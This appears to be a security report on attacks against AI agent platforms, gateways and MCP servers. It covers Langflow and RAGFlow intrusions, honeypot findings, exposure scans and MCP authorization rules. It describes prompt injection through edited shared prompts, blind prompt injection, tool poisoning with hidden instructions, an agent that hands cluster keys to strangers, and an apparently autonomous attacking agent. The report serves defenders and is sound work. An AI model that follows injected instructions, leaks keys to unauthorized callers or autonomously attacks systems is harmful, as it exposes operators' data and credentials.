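An attacker who breaks into a gateway can steal keys and read requests. Breaking into the platform that configures or runs the agents can do more damage, because the attacker can also change what the agents do. These platforms' flaws again involve the assumption that anyone who can reach a server may use it. Older tools for controlling many machines from one place show how serious a missing login check can be.

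### From Salt and Ansible to Nacos

Configuration management tools let an administrator set up many machines at once. In Salt, a controller called the master sends commands to a small program on each machine, and that program normally runs them with full administrator rights. Ansible doesn't need such a program, because its controller logs in to each machine over the network and runs a written list of tasks. An attacker who takes over either controller can command every machine it manages.

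Attackers did this with Salt in the spring of 2020. The security company F-Secure had found that Salt's master let callers use some of its internal functions without logging in (CVE-2020-11651). One of these functions disclosed the master's key, which an attacker could use to send commands to all connected machines. F-Secure counted more than 6,000 masters open to the internet. Salt's developers released a fix on 29 April. Within days, attackers had broken into servers belonging to LineageOS, which makes a version of Android, and the publishing platform Ghost, where they installed cryptocurrency miners.

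Nacos, an open-source service that began at the Chinese company Alibaba, distributes settings instead of commands. Version 3 added a registry for MCP servers, prompts, skills and agents, according to Nacos. Nacos' *AI Registry Overview* describes how an application can use the registry to find MCP servers and fetch its prompts. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, uses Nacos as its control plane, the part that controls how everything else runs. When someone edits a prompt in Nacos, a running agent receives the new version without a restart.

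Nacos has had serious login flaws. Before version 1.4.1, it skipped the login check for any request with a header that Nacos servers used to recognise each other, and anyone could copy that header (CVE-2021-29441). Later versions, up to 2.2.0, came with a publicly known default key for signing login tokens, so anyone could forge a token if the owner hadn't changed the key. These flaws are older than the AI registry, but a similar flaw today would expose the registry too.

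Suppose 200 customer-service agents get their prompt from Nacos. An intruder who can edit that prompt could add an instruction to copy each customer's details into a web request, and all 200 agents would soon receive it. The intruder could also redirect the agents' tool calls, possibly along with their keys, by changing the listed address of an MCP server.

This danger is an inference from how Nacos works. The intrusions into AI platforms that Microsoft described in August 2026 went through other software. The result would also be less certain than with Salt, because a machine managed by Salt runs the command it receives, while a model might refuse a suspicious instruction and can use only the tools it has. But the intruder's text would arrive as part of the agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow.

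### Langflow's automatic administrator login

There is much more evidence of attacks on the workflow builder Langflow, which IBM owns through its purchase of the software company DataStax. Langflow agents are built from blocks that can contain the user's own Python code, so an administrator can run code on the server as part of ordinary work. The login is therefore the main barrier to a stranger doing the same.

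Until October 2026, Langflow's automatic login setting was on by default and gave every visitor a superuser session, which has full administrator rights, without asking for a password. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that the setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, even though its description in the code warned that it should only be used for development.

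IBM announced fixes for the consequences three times in four months:

| Date of bulletin, 2026 | What a caller without an account could get | Version IBM said to install |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | An administrator token and, by combining it with another weakness, control of the server | 1.10.1 |
| 21 August | Treatment as an administrator by some of Langflow's MCP addresses | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October | A way past the login, and code execution on the server | 1.13.0 |

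The first July bulletin, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), describes a Langflow login endpoint that gave any caller a superuser token valid for 365 days (CVE-2026-9103). Langflow also had loose rules about which websites could read its responses, so a malicious page might have collected a token through a visitor's browser, even if Langflow was running on a private network.

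On the same day, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) described how an attacker could use the token to take over the machine (CVE-2026-9198). Langflow checked whether a user's code was valid. Python runs some parts of a function as soon as a program defines it, so the check ran the attacker's code. LiteLLM's developers made a similar mistake in their connection test.

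The October bulletin lists two flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, both of which IBM rates 9.8 out of 10. CVE-2026-93680 lets them bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets them run code. IBM also says that one flaw in the bulletin is an incomplete fix of the automatic login and that another allows code execution through MCP "tool enumeration" (asking a server to list its tools). In the blog post *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, the commentator Trent (2026) matches the first description to CVE-2026-93680 and the second to CVE-2026-110186.

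Langflow can offer its flows (the agents and workflows that people build in it) as tools to other AI applications through MCP. In Trent's account, an attacker with an administrator session finds the tools for editing flows, adds a block of Python code to a flow and has Langflow run it. If this account is right, turning off automatic login should block the whole chain. IBM doesn't confirm that, and The Hacker News notes that the bulletin leaves open whether servers with automatic login off are vulnerable. An owner who has turned it off should therefore still upgrade.

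Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools used by security testers, already has a module for the login bypass. The module connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the tools, but doesn't run any code. Its author tested it on Langflow 1.8.4 with automatic login turned on. According to *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026), nobody had reported real attacks using the new flaws by 3 November.

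### What attackers did with older Langflow flaws

*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, lists twelve earlier Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of them for the first time in 2026. VulnCheck ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through three of the flaws. Many of those attacks may have come from the same automated scanners, and all of them hit decoys, so the count doesn't show how many companies were harmed.

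The decoys are more useful for showing what intruders do once inside. VulnCheck set up one decoy on 12 May with automatic login enabled, and an attacker was running commands on it eight days later. Over the next two weeks, the attacker installed remote-control software and a program that collected credentials.

Another attacker entered a second decoy in April through CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw that had been public for a year. By late May the machine was mining cryptocurrency. In June the attacker switched off the machine's audit log, broke in again through a newer Langflow flaw and began scanning for other targets. The log would have been one of the owner's best records of the intrusion, so owners have good reason to copy such logs to another machine as they are written.

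SecurityWeek reports attempts to exploit yet another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, in which attackers looked for environment variables and secret keys.

### Why Langflow's fixes were incomplete

Trent reports that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the administrator token, but that Langflow still issued one to anyone who asked. The shorter life did little good because an attacker could request a new token at any time. IBM's description of an incomplete fix is consistent with this, but only Trent reports the shorter token life.

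The August bulletin, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, also describes an incomplete fix. Langflow lets project owners choose how MCP callers must identify themselves, and the default is "none". The code that determined when a key was required did not account for this default. In one configuration, Langflow therefore treated a caller with no key as the system's administrator. Giving unidentified callers no rights would have been safer, because the same mistake would then have caused an error message instead of an intrusion.

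Other Langflow flaws arose because several web addresses led to the same action and the developers protected only some of them. One setting was supposed to let only administrators add their own code. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* explains that the address for adding code enforced this rule, but the address for building a flow accepted the same code from any user. The August bulletin describes old build addresses that still worked but lacked the ownership check that their replacement had, so any user could run another customer's private flows.

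A more reliable design puts the check in the function that runs the code, so that every request has to pass through it. The developers could then test each address as a logged-out visitor, an ordinary user and an administrator. A product with hundreds of addresses needs many tests, but a program can generate most of them from the list of addresses.

Turning off automatic login in July would also have been a more complete fix, but a disruptive one. Langflow 1.13.0 turned it off in October, and people who used automatic login have to prepare their accounts for a password before they upgrade. The Hacker News warns users who get locked out not to reinstall Langflow, because that can permanently delete their flows.

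IBM released 1.12.8 on the same day as 1.13.0, but anyone who chose the smaller update kept all four flaws listed in the October bulletin. On 3 December, Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) listed a new flaw in 1.13.0 that lets a user with an ordinary account read or alter data without permission, and gave 1.13.1 as a version with the fix.

### New keys stolen from RAGFlow

The LiteLLM intruder took keys that the gateway already held. Microsoft describes a second case from August, in which an attacker altered RAGFlow to capture new keys as users entered them. Companies use RAGFlow to build assistants that search their documents before answering. It stores each user group's model settings, including the keys for their model providers.

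The first sign of trouble was that the RAGFlow server fetched a web address the attacker had supplied. The attacker probably learned from this that the server would make outside connections on request. Several days later, the attacker was running code inside the application.

That code found RAGFlow's files, added a hidden one and changed the startup process so that RAGFlow loaded the hidden file at every start. The file wrapped the function that saves model settings. When a user entered a key, RAGFlow saved it as usual but also sent a copy to the attacker, along with the provider and model names. If sending failed, the code suppressed the error, so the user noticed nothing.

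Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker entered through the exposed RAGFlow application but low confidence about which flaw, if any, allowed the code to run. It lists several candidates, two of which require an account. The owner therefore can't assume that fixing one flaw would have prevented the attack.

Replacing stolen keys, the usual response to a break-in, doesn't work if the altered copy of RAGFlow is still running, because each new key goes to the attacker as soon as someone enters it. The owner has to rebuild the application from a clean copy before replacing the keys. A vault doesn't help much if users still type their keys into the application's own settings page. A strict list of permitted outgoing connections would have been more useful, because it could have blocked both the early test and the later theft.

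### Attackers' commands run as Kestra workflows

Kestra is a general-purpose tool for running workflows, which are sequences of automated jobs such as collecting data, processing it and sending a report. Microsoft's account of the third August case doesn't mention any agents, but the case is still relevant because agent platforms are also built to run tasks that their users define.

Microsoft thinks the attacker got in through CVE-2026-49869, which let an outsider bypass Kestra's login. The attacker then needed no other flaw to define a workflow containing shell commands, which Kestra ran like any other. This is hard to detect with security software that looks for unusual programs, because Kestra routinely starts shell commands.

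Kestra was running in a container, which should have limited the damage, but the container had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the software that manages all the containers on a machine. The attacker used the socket to list the other containers and read their environment variables, where applications often keep database passwords and cloud keys.

The attacker then installed a cryptocurrency miner. A later workflow downloaded a script, ran it to collect data, and saved the output in Kestra's storage for small values, which left fewer files for an investigator to find.

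### Platforms exposed by default and by choice

An attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw if a platform has no login and anyone can reach it. In May 2026, Microsoft described three platforms that had no login by default. The standard installation exposed some but not all of them to the internet. Microsoft installed the first two on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines.

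| Product | On the internet by default? | What a stranger could do if it was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mage AI, for data and AI pipelines | Yes, when installed on Kubernetes with the official package | Run shell commands with almost complete control of the cluster |
| kagent, for running agents on Kubernetes | No | Ask an agent to start privileged programs or reveal keys |
| AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for designing groups of agents | No | Change the agents and read their model keys |

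Microsoft calls all of these "exploitable misconfigurations", which it defines as the result of users' choices. That is unfair to Mage AI's users, who got an open administration page by following the official installation instructions. Attackers were already exploiting the page when Microsoft reported the problem. Mage AI's developers have since turned on login by default.

Attackers can reach kagent or AutoGen Studio only if someone has opened it to outside connections. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as showing a colleague a prototype, and may not realise that there is no login. The makers are partly responsible, because a product that is safe only on a private machine could refuse outside connections until its owner sets a password.

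Attacking kagent takes little technical skill. One of its standard agents helps run the cluster, so a stranger can type a request in ordinary language and the agent will carry it out with its own permissions. This makes the agent a confused deputy even if the model works perfectly, because it hasn't been given rules about whose requests to accept. Microsoft showed that such a request could also extract the keys to the AI services used by the company running kagent. Kubernetes had stored the keys in an encoding that anyone can reverse without a password.

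### Logins and network access

Requiring a login by default would have protected Mage AI's users and kept strangers from getting administrator tokens in Langflow. Setting up the login takes the owner a minute or so during installation. But a new default doesn't protect installations still running an old version, and companies that fear losing their flows may put off the upgrade.

Requiring a login is also not enough. The attacker got past Kestra's login. The other two flaws in Langflow's October bulletin can only be exploited from an account, but an attacker can get one by stealing an employee's password. One of these flaws lets a user with few permissions make Langflow's built-in assistant write code that runs commands on the server. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes another way for a logged-in user to run commands.

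Keeping the platform on a private network is therefore worth the inconvenience, as it was for LiteLLM. This is harder with Langflow, because one reason to use it is to share agents with the public. Reiter and colleagues note that its public playground lets outsiders chat with an agent without an account. A company could make only the playground's addresses public and keep the editor private. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since the August bulletin includes a flaw in the public part that let strangers read files on the server.

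### Acting with the user's rights

Most of the damage in these cases depended on the platform's own permissions. Microsoft recommends that tools act on behalf of an identified user or agent, with only the permissions needed. It found that 15% of the remote MCP servers it saw were exposed, and blames this on servers using their own broad permissions for every caller.

For example, a company might connect its agents to the personnel system through a server that uses a single key with access to every salary. Anyone who can call that server can then read them all. If the server instead passes along proof of who is asking, the personnel system can apply its existing rules, so employees see only their own salary and managers see their team's. Someone who finds the server but has no login gets nothing, because the server has no proof of identity to pass along.

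Limiting an agent to the permissions of the user it acts for would have made a large difference to kagent, because a stranger has no right to start programs on the cluster. It does less against prompt injection. An agent acting for a manager can still leak the whole team's salaries if it follows instructions in a malicious email, because the manager has permission to read those salaries.

Scheduled workflows are also awkward because no user is present when they run. A nightly report, for example, needs its own identity with access to only the data in the report. Creating and reviewing a separate identity for each job takes work, so busy teams will be tempted to use one powerful account for all of them. Mage AI's official installation similarly gave the application nearly full control of the cluster.

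### Keeping platforms away from the container controller

Access to the Docker socket usually gives a program full control of the machine, because the program can start a new container that can open any of the machine's files. Without the socket, the attacker in the Kestra case could still have run commands, mined cryptocurrency and stolen the secrets in Kestra's own container, but would have needed another way out of that container to reach the secrets in neighbouring ones.

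Companies often grant this access so that a workflow platform can start each job in a fresh container, which keeps the jobs apart. A company that wants this separation can put a small service between the platform and the socket. The service starts only containers from an approved list and refuses requests to inspect other containers. The company can also run the jobs on a separate machine that holds no other secrets. Both options take more work than sharing the socket, but the work seems justified for a platform that runs code from many people.

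### Reviewing changes to agents

Many companies track changes to prompts less carefully than changes to their payment software. Zhuo, writing for Alibaba Cloud, describes investigations in which nobody could tell who had changed a prompt, what the previous text was or how to restore it. Alibaba recommends managing prompts in Nacos like any other setting. The problem is real, but Alibaba has an interest in this advice because it sells a hosted version of Nacos.

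If the platform kept a history of changes to each prompt, an administrator could see a sentence that an intruder had added, find the account that added it and restore the previous version. The attacker on VulnCheck's decoy switched off the audit log, so the history has to be stored where an intruder can't edit it.

The change history helps only after a change has been made, and with AgentScope a new prompt can reach running agents almost immediately. Requiring a second person to approve each change would stop an intruder with one stolen account, but not one with two, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Nacos also supports gradual release, in which a change goes to a few machines first. If a new prompt reached only 10 of the 200 customer-service agents on the first day, someone could notice strange behaviour before the other 190 received it. The company would still need a way to send an urgent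 correction to every agent immediately, and an intruder with administrator rights could use that too.

A history of settings would not have revealed the RAGFlow attack, because the attacker changed the program's files, not its settings. The owner could have detected the change by comparing the installed files with the official release, or prevented it by making the program's files read-only while it runs. RAGFlow would still need to write to its database and to a folder for uploaded documents, but there is little need for it to change its own code.

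## How many servers are exposed, and who attacks them

Many of the break-ins at gateways and agent platforms began with a server that strangers could reach. Published estimates of the share of MCP servers that are open or flawed range from about 3% to more than 40%, mainly because each study counts something different.

### Servers that answer without a login

Microsoft's figure of 15% comes from Defender for Cloud, a product that watches customers' cloud systems for security problems. The figure covers only remote MCP servers that let callers reach sensitive internal data or operations without logging in. Some of the open servers Microsoft saw were connected to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. Microsoft does not say how many servers it looked at.

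Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used a simpler test and checked whether each server required a login. They searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, and found 28,715 addresses with signs of MCP. When they sent each address MCP's opening message, 7,973 gave a valid reply. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 required a fixed key.

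An operator may leave a server open on purpose, for example if it only searches public documentation. In a random sample of the open servers, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one company's server, meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The average of the two percentages, about 28%, describes neither group of servers. The two percentages would be consistent if 37% of the open servers Zhou and colleagues found gave access to something sensitive, but their random selection suggests a much lower share. Microsoft's customers presumably run more real business systems and fewer demonstrations, so their open servers are more likely to matter.

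Other scans are also hard to combine because they count different things. Bitsight's *It’s 2 AM* counts a server as exposed only if it is on the internet and has no authorization, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Bitsight found roughly 1,000 of them. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counts 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, including those that require a login. Among the reachable services, 687 advertised control over a system, such as running commands. Any of these that didn't require a login would be very dangerous, but the report's count doesn't show how many there were.

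The number of open servers probably grew between Bitsight's count and the 3,233 that Zhou and colleagues later found, though the two teams searched in different ways. The later count also seems to include duplicates. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, 387 were redundant, for example because one operator ran several copies. If the same share of the open servers were redundant, about 2,100 would be separate servers.

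Zhou and colleagues tested the logins of 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in automatic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many MCP servers let any client register itself, because their developers can't know in advance which applications people will use. An attacker can also register a client, then trick a user into opening a sign-in link that sends the resulting access code to the attacker.

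These 119 servers aren't typical, however. The researchers tested only servers that allow automatic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. Those 316 were probably better protected.

### Flaws in the servers' code

Internet scans show which servers a stranger can reach, but a server with a proper login can still mishandle a request. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ToFu* with a program that sends tools deliberately bad input. The program uses a tool's description to work out what each argument should contain. If a tool is described as giving access to files in one folder, for example, the program requests a file elsewhere and checks whether the tool opens it.

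This matters even when the only caller is the user's own agent. Prompt injection can let a stranger influence the arguments the model writes, so a tool that relies on the model to send only sensible arguments has no protection of its own.

The program reported 508 possible flaws in 273 open-source servers. After the researchers had removed false alarms and duplicates by hand, 253 flaws in 118 servers remained:

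| Type of flaw | Number | What a hostile argument could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Appear unchanged in the tool's reply, where a web page displaying it might run it as code |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Add false entries to the server's log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Make the server contact an address it should refuse |
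| Data exfiltration | 5 | Make the server send out private data |
| Command injection | 3 | Run commands on the server's machine |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leave data behind on the disk |

More than two-thirds of the flaws are reflected output or log injection, which usually does less damage than the other types. The 64 path traversal flaws are more worrying because they can give access to files outside the permitted folder, which may include keys.

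The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 tested. The researchers had found 1,404 suitable projects with at least one tool, all fairly popular and written in Python or JavaScript, but most did not run well enough to test. Many of the untested servers needed an account with an outside service, so the sample underrepresents servers that connect to real mailboxes and databases, where a flaw would often matter most. Dividing the 118 by all 1,404 would give 8%, but that would treat every untested server as safe.

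Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* gives a lower estimate for a wider group. Its researchers used AI to search more than 19,000 code repositories for flaws and concluded that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the repositories contained one that an attacker could exploit. They found that only 4.1% of the flaws the AI reported were exploitable, so an unverified count would have been far too high.

The choice of method also affects which servers look unsafe. Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the code of the same 273 servers. It flagged 119, almost the same number as their own program, but only 71 servers were on both lists. A single scanner is therefore likely to miss some flaws.

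Oliveira and Fiser (2025), in the Trend Micro article *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended keeping keys in a `.env` file, a plain text settings file that any program running as the user can normally read. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, found that 53% of about 5,200 open-source servers relied on long-lived keys and only 8.5% used OAuth.

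The difference between Skverer's 8.5% and the 30% of servers using OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' scan isn't evidence of progress. Skverer sampled published code, much of which people run on their own computers, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers running on the internet.

Oliveira and Fiser predicted that attackers already hunting for exposed `.env` files would soon look for MCP settings too, and by September 2026 at least one was doing so. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a script that requested a long list of files from web servers, including Cursor's MCP settings. Over six days it collected 53 sets of Amazon cloud credentials, all of them fakes that raised an alarm when used. The attacker tried each set on Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to AI models, within about ten seconds of stealing it.

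### What decoy servers recorded

hrbrmstr's machines were honeypots, or decoys, which researchers put on the internet to record what attackers do. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains why they are hard to design. Attackers can use a decoy that allows too much to harm other people, but they will recognise one that allows too little as a fake and leave.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three early decoy MCP servers. One had no login, one required a key and one imitated a developer's own server. None drew attacks aimed specifically at MCP.

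Researchers ran a decoy MCP server without a login from May to July 2026, according to a summary by OffSeq, a threat-intelligence site. About 1,000 sources contacted it, 596 of them communicated using MCP, and 24 exploited the server. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and made 248 lookups in the decoy's store of secrets. Four tried to break out of the container the server ran in. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, although with so few attackers, one or two busy ones could account for much of the increase.

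The decoys are much better evidence of what opportunistic attackers look for and how they work than of how often attacks on real servers succeed. The 24 attackers out of 1,000 visitors can't be read as a success rate, because the researchers left out the login so that attackers could get in, and many of the other visitors may have been search engines or researchers who never tried. Decoys also miss attackers who choose a particular company, because a decoy has no customers or trade secrets to attract them.

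Wiz ran the most varied set of decoys. According to its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, they imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, the model server Ollama and other AI services. Wiz describes three patterns of attack.

In the first, attackers used MCP features to get in, through two of the LiteLLM flaws that CISA lists as exploited. In one attack, a fake server entry installed a cryptocurrency miner and then answered LiteLLM's connection test correctly, so an administrator would have seen a successful test. The attacker's code also deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running in memory, leaving investigators little to find.

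Wiz calls the second pattern blind prompt injection. An attacker who can't see an agent's output asks the agent to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. If the server receives the connection, the attacker knows that the agent runs commands and can send it a more harmful one. Wiz recorded the resulting commands but not the prompts, so its account of how the commands reached the agent is an inference. The inference is plausible because published instructions for such attacks work the same way.

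Attackers, not just researchers, have also started to experiment with tool poisoning. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in August an attacker placed false tool definitions containing hidden instructions on a decoy MCP server run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS thinks this was a trial for later use.

The third pattern Wiz described was what attackers did after breaking in. Their actions show that they, or the people who wrote their tools, had studied the software. On LiteLLM, they took the master key from the running program's memory because it wasn't in any file. They also asked the gateway's models to identify themselves, which would tell them whose service they could now use. On Langflow, an attacker hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might overlook it.

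### How quickly attacks arrive

AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors in a network called MadPot. Faisal reports that the attacks they recorded on known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by 80% over the same period. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) lists gateways and MCP servers among the targets.

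The number of attackers may not have risen ninefold, because a single scanner that tries one flaw on every sensor adds tens of thousands of attempts. Attackers probably also had more flaws to try, because more than 70% of the AI exploits that AWS recorded in 2026 were new to it.

林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reports that the median time for an AI-related exploit to reach a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest took 87 seconds. A server put online in the morning may therefore be attacked before its owner adds a login that afternoon.

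Updates are urgent for the same reason. Zenity Labs saw attackers use several flaws within a day of their publication. Wiz warns that attackers sometimes start earlier, after a fix appears in a project's public code but before the flaw has a CVE number. They can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

### What attackers wanted

Credentials were the most common target on the MCP decoy, where 19 of the 24 attackers looked for them. Someone later used three of the stolen keys on a live AWS account, in two cases to run AI models through Bedrock. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, in which an attacker runs expensive models at the account owner's expense.

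Criminals can also sell this access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security, an AI security company, observed in December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Automated scanners looked for AI services without proper protection, and other machines tested the ones they found, typically two to eight hours later. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The sellers could charge less than the providers because they didn't pay for the computing.

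The same decoys recorded a separate campaign that scanned for MCP servers. By late January it made up 60% of attack traffic. The campaign grew over time, so that share can't be applied to all 35,000 sessions. Cohen and Fogel attribute it to a different attacker who was preparing to enter companies' internal systems. The attacker could equally have wanted a list of targets to sell. An MCP server can let an intruder read files, query databases and run commands, whereas a stolen model account mainly provides free text generation.

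Other attackers wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, as in several of the attacks Wiz recorded. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, describes intruders who mined on gateways that had access to AI models. Mining brings in money without the need to find a buyer. Attackers who mine can also steal the keys, as in the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft recorded.

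Some intruders may want much larger sums. Wiz says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. Ransomware groups usually lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, so they could value a connected gateway more for its access to internal systems than for the keys it holds.

### Attackers with their own agents

AWS also recorded an attack that an AI agent probably carried out on its own. AWS had set up a decoy MCP server with invented tools, one of which appeared to return cloud credentials. Faisal reports that the intruder picked out this tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and tested the credentials within ten seconds. The intruder took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It created scheduled jobs to keep its access, listed storage and user accounts, and tried five ways of moving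 data out, switching when one failed.

AWS has "moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools and an ordinary script couldn't have used them. AWS accepts that a carefully written script could have been as fast. The choice of tool is weak evidence by itself, because a script could search the descriptions for words such as "credentials". The changes of method after each failure are more suggestive, though a programmer could have planned those in advance.

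If the intruder was an agent, tool descriptions helped it just as they help a legitimate user's agent, because an agent that can read them needs no prior knowledge of the company's systems. Hiding the descriptions from callers who haven't logged in would at least keep attackers without a login from getting this help.

Agents can also find new flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Amazon* that hackers linked to China used autonomous agents to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images.

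Zenity Labs saw some attackers connect ready-made hacking agents to models they had hijacked, in one case to attack a live website. The owner of a poorly protected model server may be paying for attacks on other people. Low costs also make small targets more attractive. A server holding one key with a $500 spending limit was hardly worth a day of a skilled attacker's time, but it may be worth a few minutes of running an agent, particularly when somebody else is paying for it.

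## What the protocol and official guidance now require

MCP's authorization scheme has always been optional, which helps explain the open servers in these scans. With each revision, the maintainers have tightened the rules for servers that use it. These rules mainly address the assumption that anyone who can reach a server may use it.

### Authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

The first version of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. The 26 March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added one based on the OAuth standard, in which a program sends a token, a string that represents the user's permission. That version required servers to validate tokens but did not explicitly require tokens to name the server they were for. In its main example, the MCP server also issued the tokens, so someone offering a small tool might have had to build a login system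 too.

The revision of 18 June 2025 made MCP servers "resource servers", which check tokens, and left logging users in and issuing tokens to an authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A company can therefore use its existing login service. The revision also required clients to name the server they want a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens that work elsewhere.

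On 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added a way for clients to request permissions in steps instead of all at once, and recommended a new way for unfamiliar clients to identify themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The July 2026 changelog by Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates automatic registration, the older method in which Zhou and colleagues found many flaws. Existing systems can keep using it for at least twelve months. Clients must now also check which authorization server a response came from, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. Descope, which sells login software, says in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* that these changes contain no new security idea and mostly formalize what well-built systems already did.

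The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

| Subject | Required ("must") | Recommended ("should") or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Having authorization at all | Nothing | Optional. Remote servers that have it should follow these rules, while STDIO servers should take their keys from the environment |
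| Which server a token is for | The client names the server, and the server accepts only tokens issued for it | Nothing further |
| Passing tokens on | A server never forwards a client's token to another service | Nothing further |
| Who sent the sign-in response | The client checks the sender's name if the response includes one | The authorization server includes its name |
| Permissions | The client treats the permissions a server asks for as the ones the request needs | The client asks for no more than it needs |
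| Token lifetime | For apps that can't keep a secret of their own, the tokens used for renewal change regularly | Access tokens expire quickly |

The first row weakens all the others, because the requirements apply only to developers who choose to use authorization. Some operators leave a server open on purpose, but the maintainers could require them to declare it public before it accepts unauthenticated requests, which would at least keep operators from leaving one open by accident.

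### How a client gets a token

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows one request through the July rules. A user asks a desktop assistant to fetch the third-quarter board presentation from the company's file store, a remote MCP server the assistant has never contacted.

1. The assistant sends the request without a token. The file store refuses it and points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
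2. The assistant identifies itself to that authorization server. Under the newer method, its identifier is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the application.
3. The assistant creates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret, the file store's address and the permission wanted, such as reading one folder.
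4. The user logs in and agrees. The browser returns a code to the assistant, usually with the name of the authorization server that issued it. The assistant compares this name with the one it recorded in advance.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for a token, sending the original secret and the file store's address again. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't do this without the secret.
6. The assistant repeats its first request with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, names the file store and covers this request, and then returns the presentation.

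The name check in step 4 is the main addition of July 2026. A client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a hostile server could try to make the client send it a code issued by an honest server. Comparing names prevents this, but only if the honest server supplies its name. If that server neither supplies a name nor announces that it will, the client proceeds without the check. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

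### Why a token names one server

Suppose the same company uses an outside supplier's MCP server to book meeting rooms, and that server and the file store trust the same authorization server. When an employee books a room, the assistant sends the supplier's server a token. If the token identified only the employee, the supplier, or anyone who had broken into its server, could present it to the file store and read the employee's documents. If the token also names the booking server as its intended recipient, a file store that checks for this will reject it.

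The authorization server also has to support tokens that name their intended recipient. Clients must request these tokens whether or not the server supports them, but an older authorization server may ignore the request. The file store must then verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token. If the authorization server never names a recipient, enforcing this check would lock out every user, so a developer may be tempted to drop it.

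The ban on passing tokens along applies when a server calls another service. For example, the file store might keep its documents in a separate storage service, and forwarding the employee's token there would be the easiest option for its developer. The specification requires the file store to obtain a separate token for the storage service instead.

Forwarding can make the file store a confused deputy. Suppose it forwards every token without checking it, and a thief has stolen the employee's token for the booking server. The thief sends this token to the file store, which forwards it to the storage service. The storage service would reject a request sent directly by the thief, but it relies on the file store to have checked the token, so it returns the documents of the employee named in the token. Model Context Protocol adds that forwarding makes such incidents harder to investigate, because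 the storage service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program.

*ADR-005*, a design note for an MCP server that connects agents to the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, records that the server made this mistake by sending Nextcloud the tokens meant for itself. The planned fix has a default mode, in which one token names both the MCP server and Nextcloud, and an optional mode, in which the server exchanges the token it receives for a new one. The optional mode fits the July rules better because they call for a separate token for the second service. If the server still forwards the shared token in the default mode, anyone who steals it from the MCP server can also use it on Nextcloud.

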